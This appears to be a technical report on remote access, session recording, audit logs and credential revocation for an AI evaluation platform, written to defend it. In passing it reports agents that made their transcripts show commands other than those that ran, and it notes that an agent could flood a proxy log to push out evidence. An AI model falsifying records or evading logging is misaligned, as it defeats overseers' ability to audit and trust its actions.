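{"src": ["group:platform"], "dst": ["tag:build"], "ip": ["tcp:22"]}
```

A new Tailscale network has a default rule that lets every device connect to every other device. If an administrator deletes it, the network allows only the connections that other rules permit. An organisation that keeps the default rule has a network about as open as the old VPNs that Tailscale's marketing criticises.

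Some systems, such as a managed database, cannot run Tailscale. Administrators reach these through a subnet router, a machine on both the VPN and the private network that forwards VPN traffic to a range of private addresses. Hawk uses one. In METR's *New Environment Setup*, the operator chooses the private network's address range, adds it to Tailscale's rules and makes the platform's load balancer private. The operator also sends Tailscale users' look-ups for the platform's domain to the private network's name server, and stores a key that lets the router join the VPN.

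The guide's example range, 10.13.0.0/16, contains 65,536 addresses. A rule that opened this range on every port would give each engineer network access to everything the router can reach, including the database. A narrower rule could permit only port 443 on the load balancer.

A subnet router also complicates checks on the health of people's laptops. Hawk can install CrowdStrike's security software on the router and pass the software's score to Tailscale, but METR points out that this score describes the router, not the traffic passing through it. An infected laptop could send packets through a healthy router, so the operator has to check the laptops separately.

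### A session broker, with AWS Session Manager

With AWS Session Manager, a small program on the build machine, the SSM Agent, connects out to AWS over HTTPS and keeps the connection open. The machine therefore needs no public address, and its firewall can refuse every inbound connection.

The engineer signs in to AWS and asks for a session on the build machine, either in a web browser or from a command line. According to AWS's *Amazon Systems Manager Session Manager*, the service authenticates the engineer and checks both their IAM policy permissions and settings such as session limits. It sends the agent a message only after these checks, and the agent then opens a two-way channel to the service. The engineer's commands travel through AWS to the agent, and the output returns the same way.

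AWS checks identity before anything reaches the build machine, whereas an SSH server has to answer a stranger's connection to reject it, and a flaw in its login code could let the stranger in. However, the build machine relies entirely on AWS's check. By default, all sessions also run under one local account with administrator rights, so the machine's own logs do not show which engineer did what. Barking Iguana describes a setting that gives each engineer a separate local account.

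The machine needs permissions too. *Connect to an Amazon EC2 instance by using Session Manager* (Cornick, Bastikoppa and Ron) describes how an administrator creates an IAM role for the agent, attaches it to a Linux server and opens a shell from a browser. Without the role, the agent cannot identify itself to AWS and nobody can start a session.

A policy for staff can name individual machines or cover every machine with a certain tag. It can also limit on-call engineers' access to their rotation, an example AWS gives. For staff who need to restart a service but don't need a shell, an administrator can define a session type that runs a single command.

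The agent needs an outbound route to AWS, which a NAT gateway can provide. An operator can instead create private endpoints for the service, which keep the traffic on Amazon's network and let people open sessions on a machine with no route to the internet.

This design is a poor fit for sandboxes because the broker's agent needs outbound access and cloud credentials, both of which Hawk deliberately withholds from them. A model with root could read the credentials as easily as the agent can. This kind of broker belongs on trusted machines such as build servers and nodes.

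People can run commands inside a Kubernetes sandbox through the Kubernetes API, as the runner does. The API works as a session broker because it checks the caller's permissions and relays a session to one container.

### The designs compared

The table assumes that each design is set up in the usual way. The last row also assumes that a thief has an unlocked laptop on which the engineer is still signed in.

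| | SSH through a jump host | Tailscale | AWS Session Manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open inbound ports | Port 22 on the jump host, and on each machine for connections from it | Usually none to the internet; services still listen for VPN traffic | None |
| Unit of permission | A machine, through its list of keys | Anything from the whole network to one port on one machine | A session of a given type on a given machine |
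| Protocols carried | SSH, and other TCP connections by port forwarding | Any network traffic the rules permit | A shell, single commands, or one forwarded TCP port per session |
| Dependence on an outside service | None beyond the cloud host | Coordination server for new devices and rule changes; existing connections can continue | AWS carries every session, so an outage ends them all |
| What a stolen laptop can reach | Every machine that accepts the engineer's key | Every address and port the rules give that device, subject to each service's own login | The machines the engineer's AWS permissions cover, and what can be reached from them |

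The last row favours the broker less than it may appear to. A thief with a shell on the build machine can run a database client there and try to reach whatever the build machine can reach, so the thief is working inside the private network even though the laptop never joins it. The broker limits the damage only if the machines it gives access to have narrow network rules.

### Tunnels through a broker

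Engineers can run SSH through Session Manager instead of connecting directly. The build machine's SSH server still checks the engineer's key, but port 22 stays closed in the firewall because the agent makes the final connection from inside the machine. Session Manager can also forward a port to the engineer's laptop, either from the machine itself or from another host the machine can reach, such as a database.

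Forwarding a database connection through a session broker does much the same job as using a jump host. It lets the engineer's own programs exchange data with a private system, but the broker can no longer monitor what they do. According to AWS, session logging is unavailable for SSH and port forwarding because Session Manager serves only as a tunnel.

AWS checks identity before allowing each new tunnel, as it does for a shell, and the tunnel gives the engineer's laptop access to one port rather than the whole network. An administrator can also permit shells and refuse tunnels, since AWS defines them as different session types. The service can still reasonably be called a session broker, but an organisation that chose it for the transcripts should probably turn tunnelling off, because tunnels don't produce them.

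### A VPN with one open port

The Tailscale rule above lets engineers reach port 22 on the build machines. A tighter rule could limit an engineer to one machine, giving access much like that of a single port forward through Session Manager.

Tailscale (2026) argues that traditional VPNs and bastions often expose much of the private network to anyone who gets inside. As an alternative, it describes a connector for Cleric, a company whose AI agent works on customers' systems. The customer lists the internal services that the agent may use, and the agent gets access to those services instead of a set of subnets. Tailscale sells this alternative, and a traditional VPN can also have strict firewall rules, so its argument depends on how often administrators write them.

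A VPN that opens only one port still differs from a session broker in when it checks identity. Tailscale checks the engineer's identity when the laptop joins the network and at later sign-ins, and between those checks the laptop can use the port at any time. AWS Session Manager checks at the start of each session. Malicious software on the laptop could therefore try the VPN port without a new identity check. It could also start a brokered session if the engineer's AWS login were still valid, so the difference depends partly on how long logins last.

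### A VPN in front of a web login

Evaluation staff do much of their work in web pages that require a login, and METR's March 2026 incident is evidence that a VPN adds useful protection even there. Only a Google login protected the agent dashboard, and when it failed, the dashboard was open to the internet for several days. METR suspects that the attacker found it by searching lists of newly registered websites. Public logs of web certificates are one source of such lists, so a new site can attract attention within hours of getting its certificate.

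If the dashboard had been reachable only over a VPN, the same flaw would have exposed it to METR's staff but not to strangers. But a VPN on the main platform does not protect a machine set up elsewhere, as the researcher's was. METR's later changes therefore included clearer rules on where staff may put its credentials and a security review before a researcher publishes an application.

The May 2026 incident involved METR's public transcript viewer, which a VPN could not have protected because METR intended the public to use it. METR had accidentally exposed a database query tool through the viewer, and a bug in the tool could have revealed unpublished results. An outside researcher reported the bug, and METR took the tool offline and paid a bounty. METR now keeps public applications in an environment separate from its internal systems, so that a mistake in a public application should not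 expose internal data.

### What METR runs and what Hawk does by default

According to METR's *System and Organization Controls Report (SOC 2® Type 1)*, staff needed the Tailscale VPN to open METR's platform in August 2025, and the platform accepted inbound connections only over HTTPS to designated web pages. An outside auditor judged that METR had designed its controls suitably as of 1 August, but a Type 1 audit does not test whether controls work over the following months. This audit also excluded developers' sandboxes and non-production accounts.

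By February 2026, METR staff had to pass several checks to reach a model. According to METR (2026), they could sign in only with FIDO2, a standard in which a hardware key or the device itself proves the person's identity to a specific site. Most services also accepted logins only from laptops that METR had approved. The VPN required METR's single sign-on, the model endpoints sat in private networks, and an internal proxy checked a token on every request to a model.

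A new Hawk installation is more open than this. By default, its load balancer and Kubernetes API both accept connections from the internet, and Tailscale is optional. Both require credentials, but anyone can load the viewer's page and try the login, and anyone on the internet could try to exploit a flaw in either service. METR recommends that production operators consider making both private.

Operators who don't want a VPN can limit the public load balancer to certain source addresses, such as those of an office network. Such a list doesn't automatically admit Tailscale users, because their laptops normally reach the load balancer's public address over the ordinary internet, from a home or café address. The Kubernetes API has a separate list, so restricting one doesn't restrict the other.

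Whichever route people take, Hawk requires them to sign in with an account from the organisation's identity provider or from a user directory that Hawk creates on AWS. The login produces a signed token listing the person's groups, and Hawk's API checks the token on each request for data. This check matters more when the load balancer is public, because METR says the security boundary is then the token rather than the network. The token broker, which exchanges a user's token for temporary AWS credentials, sits behind the same load balancer.

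### Hawk's relay for live runs

Engineers can use Hawk's relay to approve or reject an agent's actions, watch the model's conversation, send the model messages, and cancel a single command or a whole sample. The relay is a session broker because it checks a person and connects them to one run without giving their laptop a route into the cluster.

An engineer must first switch on the run's control channel with one line in the run file. A separate setting lists the tools that require approval. METR's *Babysitting Evals (ACP Control Channel)* gives an example in which every shell command waits for a decision and everything else proceeds. Without such a list, the engineer can still watch and cancel the run, but it never pauses for approval.

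To attach from a terminal, the engineer types `hawk acp` and the run's name. The command opens a port on the laptop and makes an encrypted connection to the relay, sending the engineer's Hawk login token. The relay checks with Hawk's API whether the current access policy lets this person change this run. If the policy is missing or incomplete, the API denies the request. If the policy allows the change, the relay finds the run's pod and connects to a control program inside it.

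Steering a run requires stricter permission than reading its results. Hawk sorts models into groups, and a person needs write access to the group of every model in the run and to any restricted code the run uses. Someone cleared only for one company's unreleased model could not steer a run that also included another company's.

The port on the laptop is the weak point. METR's *CLI Reference* warns that it requires no login, so any program on the laptop can use the open port to reach the run as the engineer. (Ports that SSH or Session Manager forward to a laptop usually have the same weakness.) The engineer can also have Hawk connect to a different port in the run's pod, which turns the relay into a general tunnel to the trusted side of the platform.

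People who only approve or reject commands can use the web viewer, which gives them narrower access. It cannot send general control messages or open other ports, and Hawk checks the reviewer's access again before sending each decision. If more than 64 approvals are waiting, the page closes without answering any of them, and the engineer has to use the terminal.

Slow reviewers can also affect the result. By default, an approval request waits indefinitely, but the wait counts toward the sample's time limit if it has one. An agent could therefore fail a task because its reviewer took too long to respond.

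The relay also can't detect whether a person is at the keyboard. METR designed the channel so that a program can use it, and its sample program approves every command unless the user tells it to reject them all. An organisation that relies on human approval has to check by other means that a human is giving it.

### Choosing between a broker and a VPN

A broker is the better choice when people need occasional command-line access to a few machines. It authorizes each session separately, and the machines need no open ports. An administrator can give a contractor access to one server for one week without putting the contractor's laptop on the network. Because the broker carries the whole session, it can normally record what people type into a shell, which a VPN does not do by itself.

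The main weakness of AWS's session broker is that several things must be working before anyone can log in. If the agent on the machine has crashed, or a network change has cut the machine's route to AWS, engineers cannot use the broker to repair it. A jump host or VPN would have a similar problem if the SSH server failed, but the organisation can keep either running without a cloud provider's session service. Using AWS's broker for machines outside EC2 also requires a paid tier.

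A VPN is better for people who use many private services throughout the day. An engineer might have the transcript viewer and a database client open while running Kubernetes commands against a private cluster. With Session Manager, each of those programs would need its own tunnel. People would probably leave the tunnels open for hours, which would make the identity check at the start of each one much less useful.

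Some of Hawk's own tools need a network route to private systems. According to METR's *Deployment*, setting up a development copy involves copying model settings between two private databases. The machine doing the copying must reach both through a VPN such as Tailscale or a tunnel through a bastion. Human test-takers also need more than a browser. AISI lets them connect VS Code to the container, and such connections usually run over SSH.

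There is little public data on how often either design fails, so the case for each rests mostly on how it works. A team whose staff need only web pages and an occasional shell could reasonably run a broker and a private web service with no general VPN access. A VPN with narrow rules seems a more practical base for a team like METR's, whose staff use web pages, databases and a cluster on the same platform.

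Many platforms use both a VPN and a web login because they protect against different faults. The VPN keeps strangers away from a web page if its login fails, and the web login stops a colleague with VPN access from reading a model's transcripts without permission. A broker such as Hawk's relay adds an access check for a particular run. Each layer also adds software to maintain and another way for staff to be locked out during an emergency.

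The layers are less independent if they all use the same login. METR's VPN relies on single sign-on, so someone who took over an engineer's account might get through both the VPN and the web login. In May 2026 the attackers tried this kind of attack, using stolen passwords and phishing messages. FIDO2 makes both methods much harder because a password alone is not enough and a fake login page cannot reuse a proof made for the real site. It does not help once a thief has a laptop on which the engineer has already signed in.

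## Recording commands and traffic for audit

After an engineer uses a shell on a private machine, or an agent downloads files from the internet, the organisation may need to find out exactly what happened. An evaluation platform can keep five kinds of record, each covering only part of the activity. Operators have to switch some of them on.

### Five kinds of record

A session transcript is the recorded input and output of one interactive session. If an engineer types `./cleanup.sh` on a build machine, the transcript contains that line and whatever the script prints. It doesn't contain the commands inside the script, or anything other people and programs did on the machine during the session.

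Inspect writes a log for each task, which serves as the transcript of the model's run. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, the log contains the task's settings, a list of events, and each sample's input, output and score. An investigator can read which commands the model requested and the results it got back. If a command starts a background program, the transcript won't show what that program does later unless its output reaches the runner.

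An operating-system process log lists the programs that start on a machine, usually with the time, account and arguments. It would include each program that `cleanup.sh` launched, but not what the programs printed. Hawk's nearest equivalent is CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, which operators can install on the cluster's nodes. METR warns that sensor versions up to 7.30 detect nothing on version 6.18 of the Linux kernel. The nodes for gVisor, Kata and Nitro sandboxes, which hold the most strictly isolated agents, run that kernel version. Even a working sensor on the node would not list the programs inside a microVM, because a microVM has its own kernel.

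A network log lists connections. AWS's version, VPC flow logs, records addresses, ports and amounts of data, but not the content. A proxy that decrypts traffic can also log the method and path of each request.

The fifth record is the cloud provider's log of management calls, which on AWS is CloudTrail. By default, it records requests to AWS itself, such as changing a firewall rule or opening a Session Manager session. Each entry includes the request's parameters unless they exceed 100 kilobytes. Activity inside a machine doesn't appear unless it involves a request to AWS. Reading a file in S3 does involve one, but *Enabling Logs in Session Manager*, a tutorial from the cloud security firm Securosis, explains that AWS treats such reads as "data events". AWS records those only for customers who turn the feature on and pay for it.

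### How Session Manager records a session

Session Manager can save the transcript of a shell session to S3 or to CloudWatch Logs, AWS's log storage service. With CloudWatch, it can also stream the transcript during the session. According to AWS's *Enabling and disabling session logging*, the transcript contains the commands people enter and the output, depending on the organisation's settings. On Linux machines, the transcript may be incomplete unless the `screen` program is installed.

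A password typed during a session can end up in the transcript. AWS suggests commands that stop the terminal from displaying secrets as people type them. These only help if people remember to use them, so an organisation should assume that its transcripts contain some passwords.

The SSM Agent on the server that the person is logged in to appears to write the transcript, as the Securosis tutorial concludes. While preparing it, the author turned on logging to an encrypted S3 bucket, a storage area for files, and could no longer open a session. The server had no network route to S3, and adding one fixed the problem. The server's own IAM role also needed permission to write to the bucket. These two requirements are good evidence for the conclusion, because a central AWS service would need neither the server's route nor its permissions.

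Session Manager gives people administrator rights on the machine by default, so they could interfere with the agent that records them there or misuse the machine's role. Streaming the text to CloudWatch reduces the risk of tampering, since lines that have already left the machine are harder to change. The tutorial's policy also lets the machine write anywhere in the log bucket, and S3 by default replaces a file when a new one has the same name. An intruder who knew the names of other transcripts could therefore overwrite them. Setting the bucket to keep old versions reduces this risk.

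SSH tunnels and forwarded ports produce no transcript because SSH encrypts everything between the laptop and the destination, and because a forwarded port may carry something other than terminal text, such as a database connection or a web download.

CloudTrail still records that the session began. To forward a port, the engineer has to specify a session document, which defines the type of session. In AWS's example, the document is `AWS-StartPortForwardingSession` and the request links port 80 on the server to port 56789 on the laptop. The request fails if the engineer's IAM policy doesn't allow that document.

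Administrators can also receive a notification when someone starts, resumes or terminates a session. AWS's *Logging session activity* explains that these notifications depend on CloudTrail. An action inside the session that makes no call to AWS, such as typing `exit`, doesn't trigger one. For a tunnel, an investigator therefore usually has a record of when the session started and ended, but not of the commands run during it.

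### How Tailscale records a session

Tailscale's recorder works only with Tailscale SSH sessions, in which Tailscale's software on the destination machine handles the SSH login. It does not record ordinary SSH sessions that cross the VPN, so on Hawk it cannot record sessions with machines that sit behind the subnet router and don't run Tailscale.

The destination machine streams the session to a recorder, a program that the organisation runs elsewhere on its VPN. The recorder saves the session to disk or S3. Tailscale cannot read the stream, because the two machines encrypt it between themselves. The feature was still in beta in January 2026. It can also record Kubernetes sessions and API requests, which is useful on a platform where staff can run commands in a sandbox through the Kubernetes API.

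The recording contains the terminal's output but no keystrokes, so it omits a password typed at a prompt that displays nothing but includes a key that someone prints to the screen. Older versions of the file-copying program `scp` can also put the contents of a transferred file in the recording.

Commands appear in the recording only because terminals normally display what people type, so a text search can miss them. Tailscale points out that staff can search recordings as text, but in its sample, where someone types `echo hi`, the typed letters appear in separate entries. The whole command appears together only because that person's shell also puts it in the window title. If the shell didn't do this, a search for the full command would have found nothing.

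Administrators turn on recording separately for each SSH access rule. If no recorder is reachable, Tailscale by default lets the session go ahead unrecorded, which it calls failing open. Setting `enforceRecorder` to true makes the rule fail closed, so Tailscale refuses new sessions and ends open ones when no recorder is reachable. If two rules allow the same connection but have different settings, the rule listed first applies.

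A full disk causes more trouble. Tailscale warns that the recorder will fail, open sessions will end and new ones will not start, and it does not limit this warning to rules that fail closed. Its instructions for fixing the problem begin with removing the recording requirement from the access rule, so the engineer who then logs in to clear the disk, which holds the old recordings, is not recorded. An organisation can make this less likely by running several recorders or storing recordings in S3.

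### Recording human test-takers

Inspect records test-takers with `script`, a Linux command that copies a terminal session to a file, and saves the result with the sample for playback. Evaluators can switch recording off. They can also have the test-taker log in under a particular user name, but some sandbox providers cannot retrieve files as that user. AISI says that Inspect then gives a warning and leaves the recordings out.

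The recording starts inside a sandbox the test-taker can control, and it captures terminal activity but not edits made in a VS Code window. It is therefore better suited to studying how an honest person solved a task than to catching someone who wants to hide their actions.

### What Hawk records

Hawk's main record of access is its API's request log. Each entry records the caller's identifier, the type of credential, the action and, where relevant, the run or sample. The credential type lets an investigator tell a logged-in user from an automated client, a run's own token or a failed login. METR excludes tokens and nearly all query strings from the log. One exception is the first 256 characters of a transcript search, which Hawk records so that a reviewer can see what someone was looking for.

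Hawk's record of downloads is weaker. Hawk often gives the user a presigned link, a web address that includes temporary permission to fetch a file directly from S3. Hawk logs who received the link and which files it covers, but S3 delivers the file without involving Hawk. The user might never open the link, or might send it to someone else, because it works for anyone who has it. Most links expire after 15 minutes and some after an hour. An operator who wants a record of the download itself needs CloudTrail's data events.

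By default, Middleman's log entry for each model call contains the user's identity, the model's public name, the number of tokens, the sizes of the request and reply, and an estimated cost. Operators can set it to store the text as well. Hawk copies the basic details of every authenticated call to a database, where people can look up their own calls and those of runs they launched. Hawk has no administrator view of other people's calls, but database administrators can still read them.

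The egress proxy logs requests from strict sandboxes with named hosts, recording the method, host, path, status code, matching rule and sample. The ordinary `hawk logs` command omits these lines, so operators read them in an archive. METR calls the log "best effort" because it can lose records, and the proxy's enforcement doesn't depend on it.

Some of the losses are deliberate. An agent that repeatedly requested a forbidden page could fill the log with refusals, so each of the proxy's two workers records at most 1,000 refusals in a burst and 10 a second after that, and reports only the number it left out. METR doesn't limit the logging of requests that the proxy forwards, but the archive drops its oldest lines when its buffer fills, so an agent could flood the log to push out a line about something it had done earlier.

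Operators can also turn on detailed logging for the results database. This records every statement made through the logins that people use. It leaves out reads by Hawk's API, which made up about 99% of the log volume in a trial. The API uses one shared login, so entries for those reads would not identify the reader. An investigator has to get the name from the API's own log.

Hawk does not set up flow logs for the platform's network or a CloudTrail trail, which saves management events to the organisation's own storage. METR's deployment has both, but they come from outside Hawk, so other operators have to arrange their own.

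Matching entries across so many separate logs takes work. METR offers optional tracing, in which the command-line tool creates an identifier for each command and sends it to the API. The API passes the trace on to the runner, so an investigator can follow one launch across all three programs.

### A file leaves through a forwarded port

Suppose a private machine runs a small web server on port 80, where staff can download a 40-megabyte archive of evaluation results. Someone using an engineer's AWS login forwards that port to a laptop, downloads the archive through it and closes the session. The operator has turned on all five kinds of record.

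| Record | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Session transcript | Nothing, because Session Manager doesn't make one for a forwarded port | The whole download |
| Model's run transcript | Nothing, because the download was not part of an evaluation | The whole download |
| Process log on the machine | At most, a process that the SSM Agent started for the session | The download, because the web server was already running |
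| Network log | Traffic from the machine to AWS, including roughly 40 megabytes sent out | The file's name, and the connection between the SSM Agent and the web server, which stayed inside the machine |
| CloudTrail | The AWS login, the time, the machine, the session document and the two ports, followed by the end of the session | The file's name and the amount of data |

An investigator could tell from these records that someone used the engineer's login to open a tunnel to the web server, and that about 40 megabytes left the machine while the tunnel was open. The timing would be suspicious, but none of the five records includes the file's name.

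The web server's access log would probably record it. Application logs are often the best way to fill this gap, because the application handles the request after any decryption. If the tunnel had led to Hawk's database, for example, the optional statement log would contain the queries.

The person would also have left better evidence by uploading the archive from a recorded shell with a command such as `curl`. The transcript and the process log would both have contained the command, including the file's name and destination.

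### Logging on the machine or outside it

Software on the machine can record commands before any encryption hides them, so it usually produces the most detailed log. But anyone who takes over the machine can stop the software or feed it false information. A log kept elsewhere is harder to tamper with but is often less detailed.

In Tailscale's design, the destination machine produces the recording and a separate machine, the recorder, stores it. An intruder with full control of the destination could falsify the recording of the rest of the session but could not change what the recorder had already saved.

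Cloudflare's *Introducing SSH command logging* argues for recording commands in the network because the alternative requires extra software on every machine. Cloudflare sells a service that does this, and says it can replay all the commands in a session even if the person passed through several jump hosts. Such a service must be able to read the SSH traffic to log commands, so an intruder who took it over might be able to read everyone's sessions. This isn't possible with a jump host that only forwards encrypted connections.

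In Inspect, the trusted runner writes the transcript of a model run outside the sandbox, so an agent can't edit the log directly. But the runner still depends on what the sandbox sends back. In the July 2026 OpenAI incident, some agents made their transcripts show commands other than the ones that ran.

Staff can change a run's transcript after the run. Inspect has functions for correcting scores that keep a history of the edits, but it also has a general function that writes a changed log back to its original location. UK AISI provides the general function for legitimate corrections. An auditor relying on a transcript would want an earlier copy that the editor could not alter. Hawk offers some protection because only the program behind its `hawk purge` command may delete old versions of a run's files, and that command is off by default.

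False log entries can be as harmful as missing ones. If an operator lets people read the stored text of their own model calls, Hawk uses Middleman's log to determine who made each call. METR warns that a program with permission to write to that log could, in some cases, add a false entry claiming another person's call and then read its text. Some standard AWS permission sets allow writing to every log in the account, so METR advises operators to let each service write only to its own log.

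### Stopping work when logging fails

If sessions continue when the recorder fails, anyone who wants to avoid being recorded has a reason to disable the recorder first. If sessions stop, a full disk or a network fault can lock out the engineers who would normally fix it. In a small example from the Securosis tutorial, a missing route to the log storage stopped its author from logging in.

Hawk's proxy writes a log line before it forwards a request, and returns an error instead if the write fails. This doesn't guarantee a permanent record, because the archive can still lose the line later. A logging fault can also look like a network fault to the agent under test. A task might then fail because the agent couldn't download a package, and whoever reads the score would need to know that the logging fault was the cause.

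Blocking sessions when the recorder is down (failing closed) seems worth the trouble for access to unreleased models or confidential results, where one unrecorded session could do lasting damage. For routine maintenance, it is probably enough to let the session continue and alert someone. Tailscale attaches this setting to individual access rules, so an organisation can do both. The organisation also needs an emergency way in for repairs, ideally with an alarm that sounds whenever anyone uses it.

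### Full content or metadata

Storing full content lets an investigator answer more questions, but it also creates a second copy of any sensitive data. At Middleman's fuller setting, Hawk removes known login headers and one standard field for an API key before storing a request. It doesn't search the rest of the text, so a password in a prompt remains in the stored copy. METR tells operators to treat the whole archive as sensitive.

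Recording model traffic also takes up storage. An agent program typically resends the whole conversation with every model call, so the total size of the stored requests grows with the square of the number of calls. If each of *n* calls adds *s* bytes to the conversation, the requests total *sn*(*n* + 1)/2 bytes. A run of 1,000 calls that each add 2 kilobytes produces a conversation of only 2 megabytes but about 1 gigabyte of requests.

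UK AISI reports that storing repeated messages once and compressing logs more efficiently made Inspect's logs about ten times smaller on typical agent benchmarks. By default, Inspect also keeps the raw request and reply only for the first few calls to each model and for calls that fail. Evaluators can set it to keep them all.

Twingate's *SSH Session Recording for Compliance* describes a product that records every command and its output, but logs only the user, time and server when someone copies a file. Twingate, which sells remote-access software, says large file contents add little value for auditors. That may be true for most companies, but after a leak an evaluation organisation would want to know which file left. Recording the file's name and a short digital fingerprint of its contents would take very little space and would usually be enough to identify it.

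### How long to keep logs, and who may read them

Hawk deletes its own service logs after 14 days unless the operator changes the setting. The API key theft at METR in March 2026 lasted three weeks. It started on a machine outside Hawk, so Hawk's retention setting did not affect it. But if a similar theft took place through Hawk and staff noticed it on the twenty-first day, the service logs from the first week would already be gone, including any sign of how the intruder got in.

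Middleman's traffic log, the Kubernetes control logs and the database log have no retention limit until an operator sets one. METR keeps its own flow logs for 365 days. The controls that an auditor reviewed in 2025 required METR to keep anti-malware logs for at least a year, with three months readily available.

Keeping logs longer helps investigators but gives an intruder more to steal. Middleman's traffic log contains email addresses, group memberships and IP addresses, and a list of who may use which models could itself be confidential. Anyone whose AWS permissions allow reading the account's CloudWatch logs can read the traffic log, so operators have to restrict those permissions themselves.

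Restricting who can read a log is harder than it sounds, as METR found with the database log. That log shows who looked at which evaluations, so METR wanted to limit it to people with emergency access. It tested two ways of doing this in a staging account. The first was a policy attached to the log, but CloudWatch applied such policies only to AWS's own services, not to people. The second was encryption with a separate key, but CloudWatch decrypted the log for anyone with permission to read it, even without permission to use the key.

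The solution that worked was to explicitly ban every identity without emergency access from reading the log. METR advises operators to also ban the setting that forwards a log to another destination, because someone could otherwise have AWS send them a copy. Monitoring products can also expose the log by accident. If an operator connects Datadog, a monitoring service, to all the account's database logs, everyone who can read logs in Datadog can read this one.

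The output of unreleased models needs further protection. When people read back their own model calls, Hawk withholds the text of calls to models that return raw reasoning, which AI companies often keep secret. But evaluators also use ordinary models to grade other models' work, and a grading request can contain the graded model's reasoning. METR lists this as a known gap. Hawk logs each time someone reads a stored text, but that log entry also expires after 14 days by default.

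### Evidence about accounts and people

All of these logs identify an account, but someone or something other than its owner may have been using it. On Hawk, an evaluation can use the account of the engineer who launched it. Unless the run uses restricted credentials, the runner holds that engineer's access token, and code in the task package can use the token to make requests that the API treats as the engineer's. With restricted credentials, the API's log doesn't attach the engineer's email address to the run's requests.

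Human approval is similarly hard to prove. When someone approves or rejects an agent's command in the web viewer, Hawk logs the account, the command's identifier and the decision. METR says these entries identify "an account, not proof of human intervention". The run's own log is weaker evidence, because a program that connects directly to the relay can supply any name. Approvals sent from the command line may also come from a script, such as METR's sample program.

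A hardware security key gives some evidence that a person was present, but usually only when they signed in. Requiring a touch of the key for each important approval would give stronger evidence, though reviewers who have to touch it hundreds of times a day might stop reading what they approve.

Misuse of a valid credential can go unnoticed for a long time, as it did after the March theft. The stolen key belonged to METR's general account for public models, where heavy usage was normal. Staff were also used to seeing odd errors about usage limits, many of which meant nothing. METR's dashboard did not show every user the requests that had hit those limits, and no unexpected bill arrived because the developer had donated the credits. METR has since extended its logging of API usage and database queries, set up monitoring for unusual use of keys, and worked to remove uninformative alerts.

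Investigators can narrow down who was responsible by comparing several records. The system logs in METR's audited design include usernames, times and both network addresses, so a request from an unfamiliar address would stand out. A request from the engineer's usual address could still come from malicious software on their laptop, and someone would have to examine the machines to find out. After tracing the March theft to the researcher's cloud server, METR copied the disks of the server and the researcher's laptop for analysis, and found no sign that the attacker had taken anything beyond the one key.

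## Credentials, revocation and stopping a run

When staff find that someone is misusing an account, they will want to revoke its access. Revoking access can mean several things, and doing only one of them may leave an intruder connected.

### What revoking access can mean

Suppose an engineer is signed in to Hawk, has a shell open on a build machine and has an evaluation running. An administrator has four ways to cut off the engineer:

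- Disabling the account prevents the engineer from signing in again.
- Refusing new sessions closes one route, for example by removing the engineer's permission to start Session Manager sessions. The account still works elsewhere.
- Invalidating tokens makes services reject credentials that the engineer already holds.
- Killing open sessions disconnects the shell.

None of these stops the evaluation by itself. The run is a program in the cluster that continues until it finishes or somebody ends it. Its model calls may eventually fail if it can't renew its credentials, but a program that the agent left running in a sandbox can continue without them.

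Ending a run doesn't necessarily invalidate its credentials. E2B, a company that rents out sandboxes for AI agents, lets a program exchange a sandbox's identity token for temporary AWS credentials. According to E2B's *Workload identity*, these credentials remain valid after the sandbox ends.

AWS's manual uses "revoke" in two ways. *Permissions for temporary security credentials* says that issued credentials "cannot be revoked", while *Disabling permissions for temporary security credentials* says "You can revoke these credentials". Both pages describe the same system, in which an administrator can't recall an issued credential but can remove its permissions.

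### Why a token outlives the decision

A service can check a token online, by asking the issuer whether it is still valid, or offline, without contacting the issuer. The token contains its owner's identity and an expiry time, signed by the issuer. In an offline check, the service verifies the signature with the issuer's public key and checks that the token hasn't expired. This is fast and works even when the issuer is down. But disabling an account doesn't change a token that was already issued, so the service keeps accepting the token until it expires.

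Changes to a person's groups are delayed in the same way, because the login token lists the groups. Someone removed from a group can keep using the old membership until the token expires.

The delay between deciding to revoke a person's access and that access ending can be limited. Let *d* be the time the change takes to reach every server that issues tokens, during which the person may still obtain a new one. Let *r* be the longest remaining life of any offline-checked token at the end of that time. Access through these tokens ends at most *d* + *r* after the decision. If the change spreads in one minute and tokens last an hour, the limit is 61 minutes. This limit doesn't cover open sessions, which can continue until something closes them if the service checked the token only at the start.

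The limit is longer if a person can exchange one token for another. Someone with a one-hour token could use it in its last minute to get a second one-hour token and have access for almost two hours. *r* therefore has to include the lifetimes of all the tokens in the longest possible chain of exchanges.

Shorter token lifetimes reduce the delay in revoking access but make runs less reliable. METR requires login tokens for Hawk to last at least 30 minutes, because a runner's model calls can fail on every retry if the tokens expire sooner. Hawk renews a run's credentials in the background, so when a call fails because its token has expired, the first retry may still use the old one. METR therefore tells engineers to allow at least two retries.

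Some services avoid part of the delay by checking again during a session. When someone reviews an agent's commands in Hawk's web viewer, Hawk closes the connection once their login expires. Hawk's relay checks the current access policy at each new connection, so a policy change may not disconnect someone who is already connected.

### Hawk's tokens and the broker

An engineer's login token shows what the engineer may do. A runner also has to show which run it belongs to, because one engineer may have many runs. Kubernetes gives each runner a job identity token for this purpose and regularly replaces the token.

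The runner sends both tokens to Hawk's token broker when it needs to read or write files in S3. The broker checks that the login token permits the operation. It then verifies the signature on the job token, checks that the token belongs to the requested job and confirms that Kubernetes issued it for a particular pod. If all the checks pass, the broker returns temporary AWS credentials for that job's files.

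Without the job token, code in one run could use a senior engineer's login token to request another run's files. Hawk's default settings only partly prevent this. If the job token is missing or wrong, the broker logs a warning but may still issue credentials to a caller whose own permissions cover all the groups attached to the results. An operator has to turn on `requireJobToken` to make the broker refuse. METR says a token for the wrong job is never an innocent mistake, but Hawk raises an alarm about it only if the operator has enabled production alarms.

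The broker always requires the job token from runs with restricted credentials. Those credentials make revocation easier, because staff can cut off the run without disabling the engineer's account.

The broker also issues GitHub tokens if the operator has set up a GitHub App (GitHub's way of giving a program its own access). Each token for a private repository can only read that repository and lasts an hour. The runner needs only its job token to get a GitHub token. METR notes that the broker checks job tokens offline, so a copied job token works for up to an hour after Kubernetes issued it.

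Hawk's shortest-lived credentials are the provisioning tokens that its Okta program uses to add and remove staff accounts. They last five minutes, and Hawk rejects any issued with a longer lifetime. This limits how long an intruder could use a copied token, but it wouldn't stop an intruder who controlled the program from requesting new ones. METR considers that program as powerful as an identity administrator for the groups it manages.

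### Credentials that many runs share

Without the GitHub App, Hawk gives every runner the same Git credential, so the operator can't revoke it for one run alone. If a run's code copies the credential, whoever has the copy can use it until the operator revokes it, which also stops every run from downloading private code.

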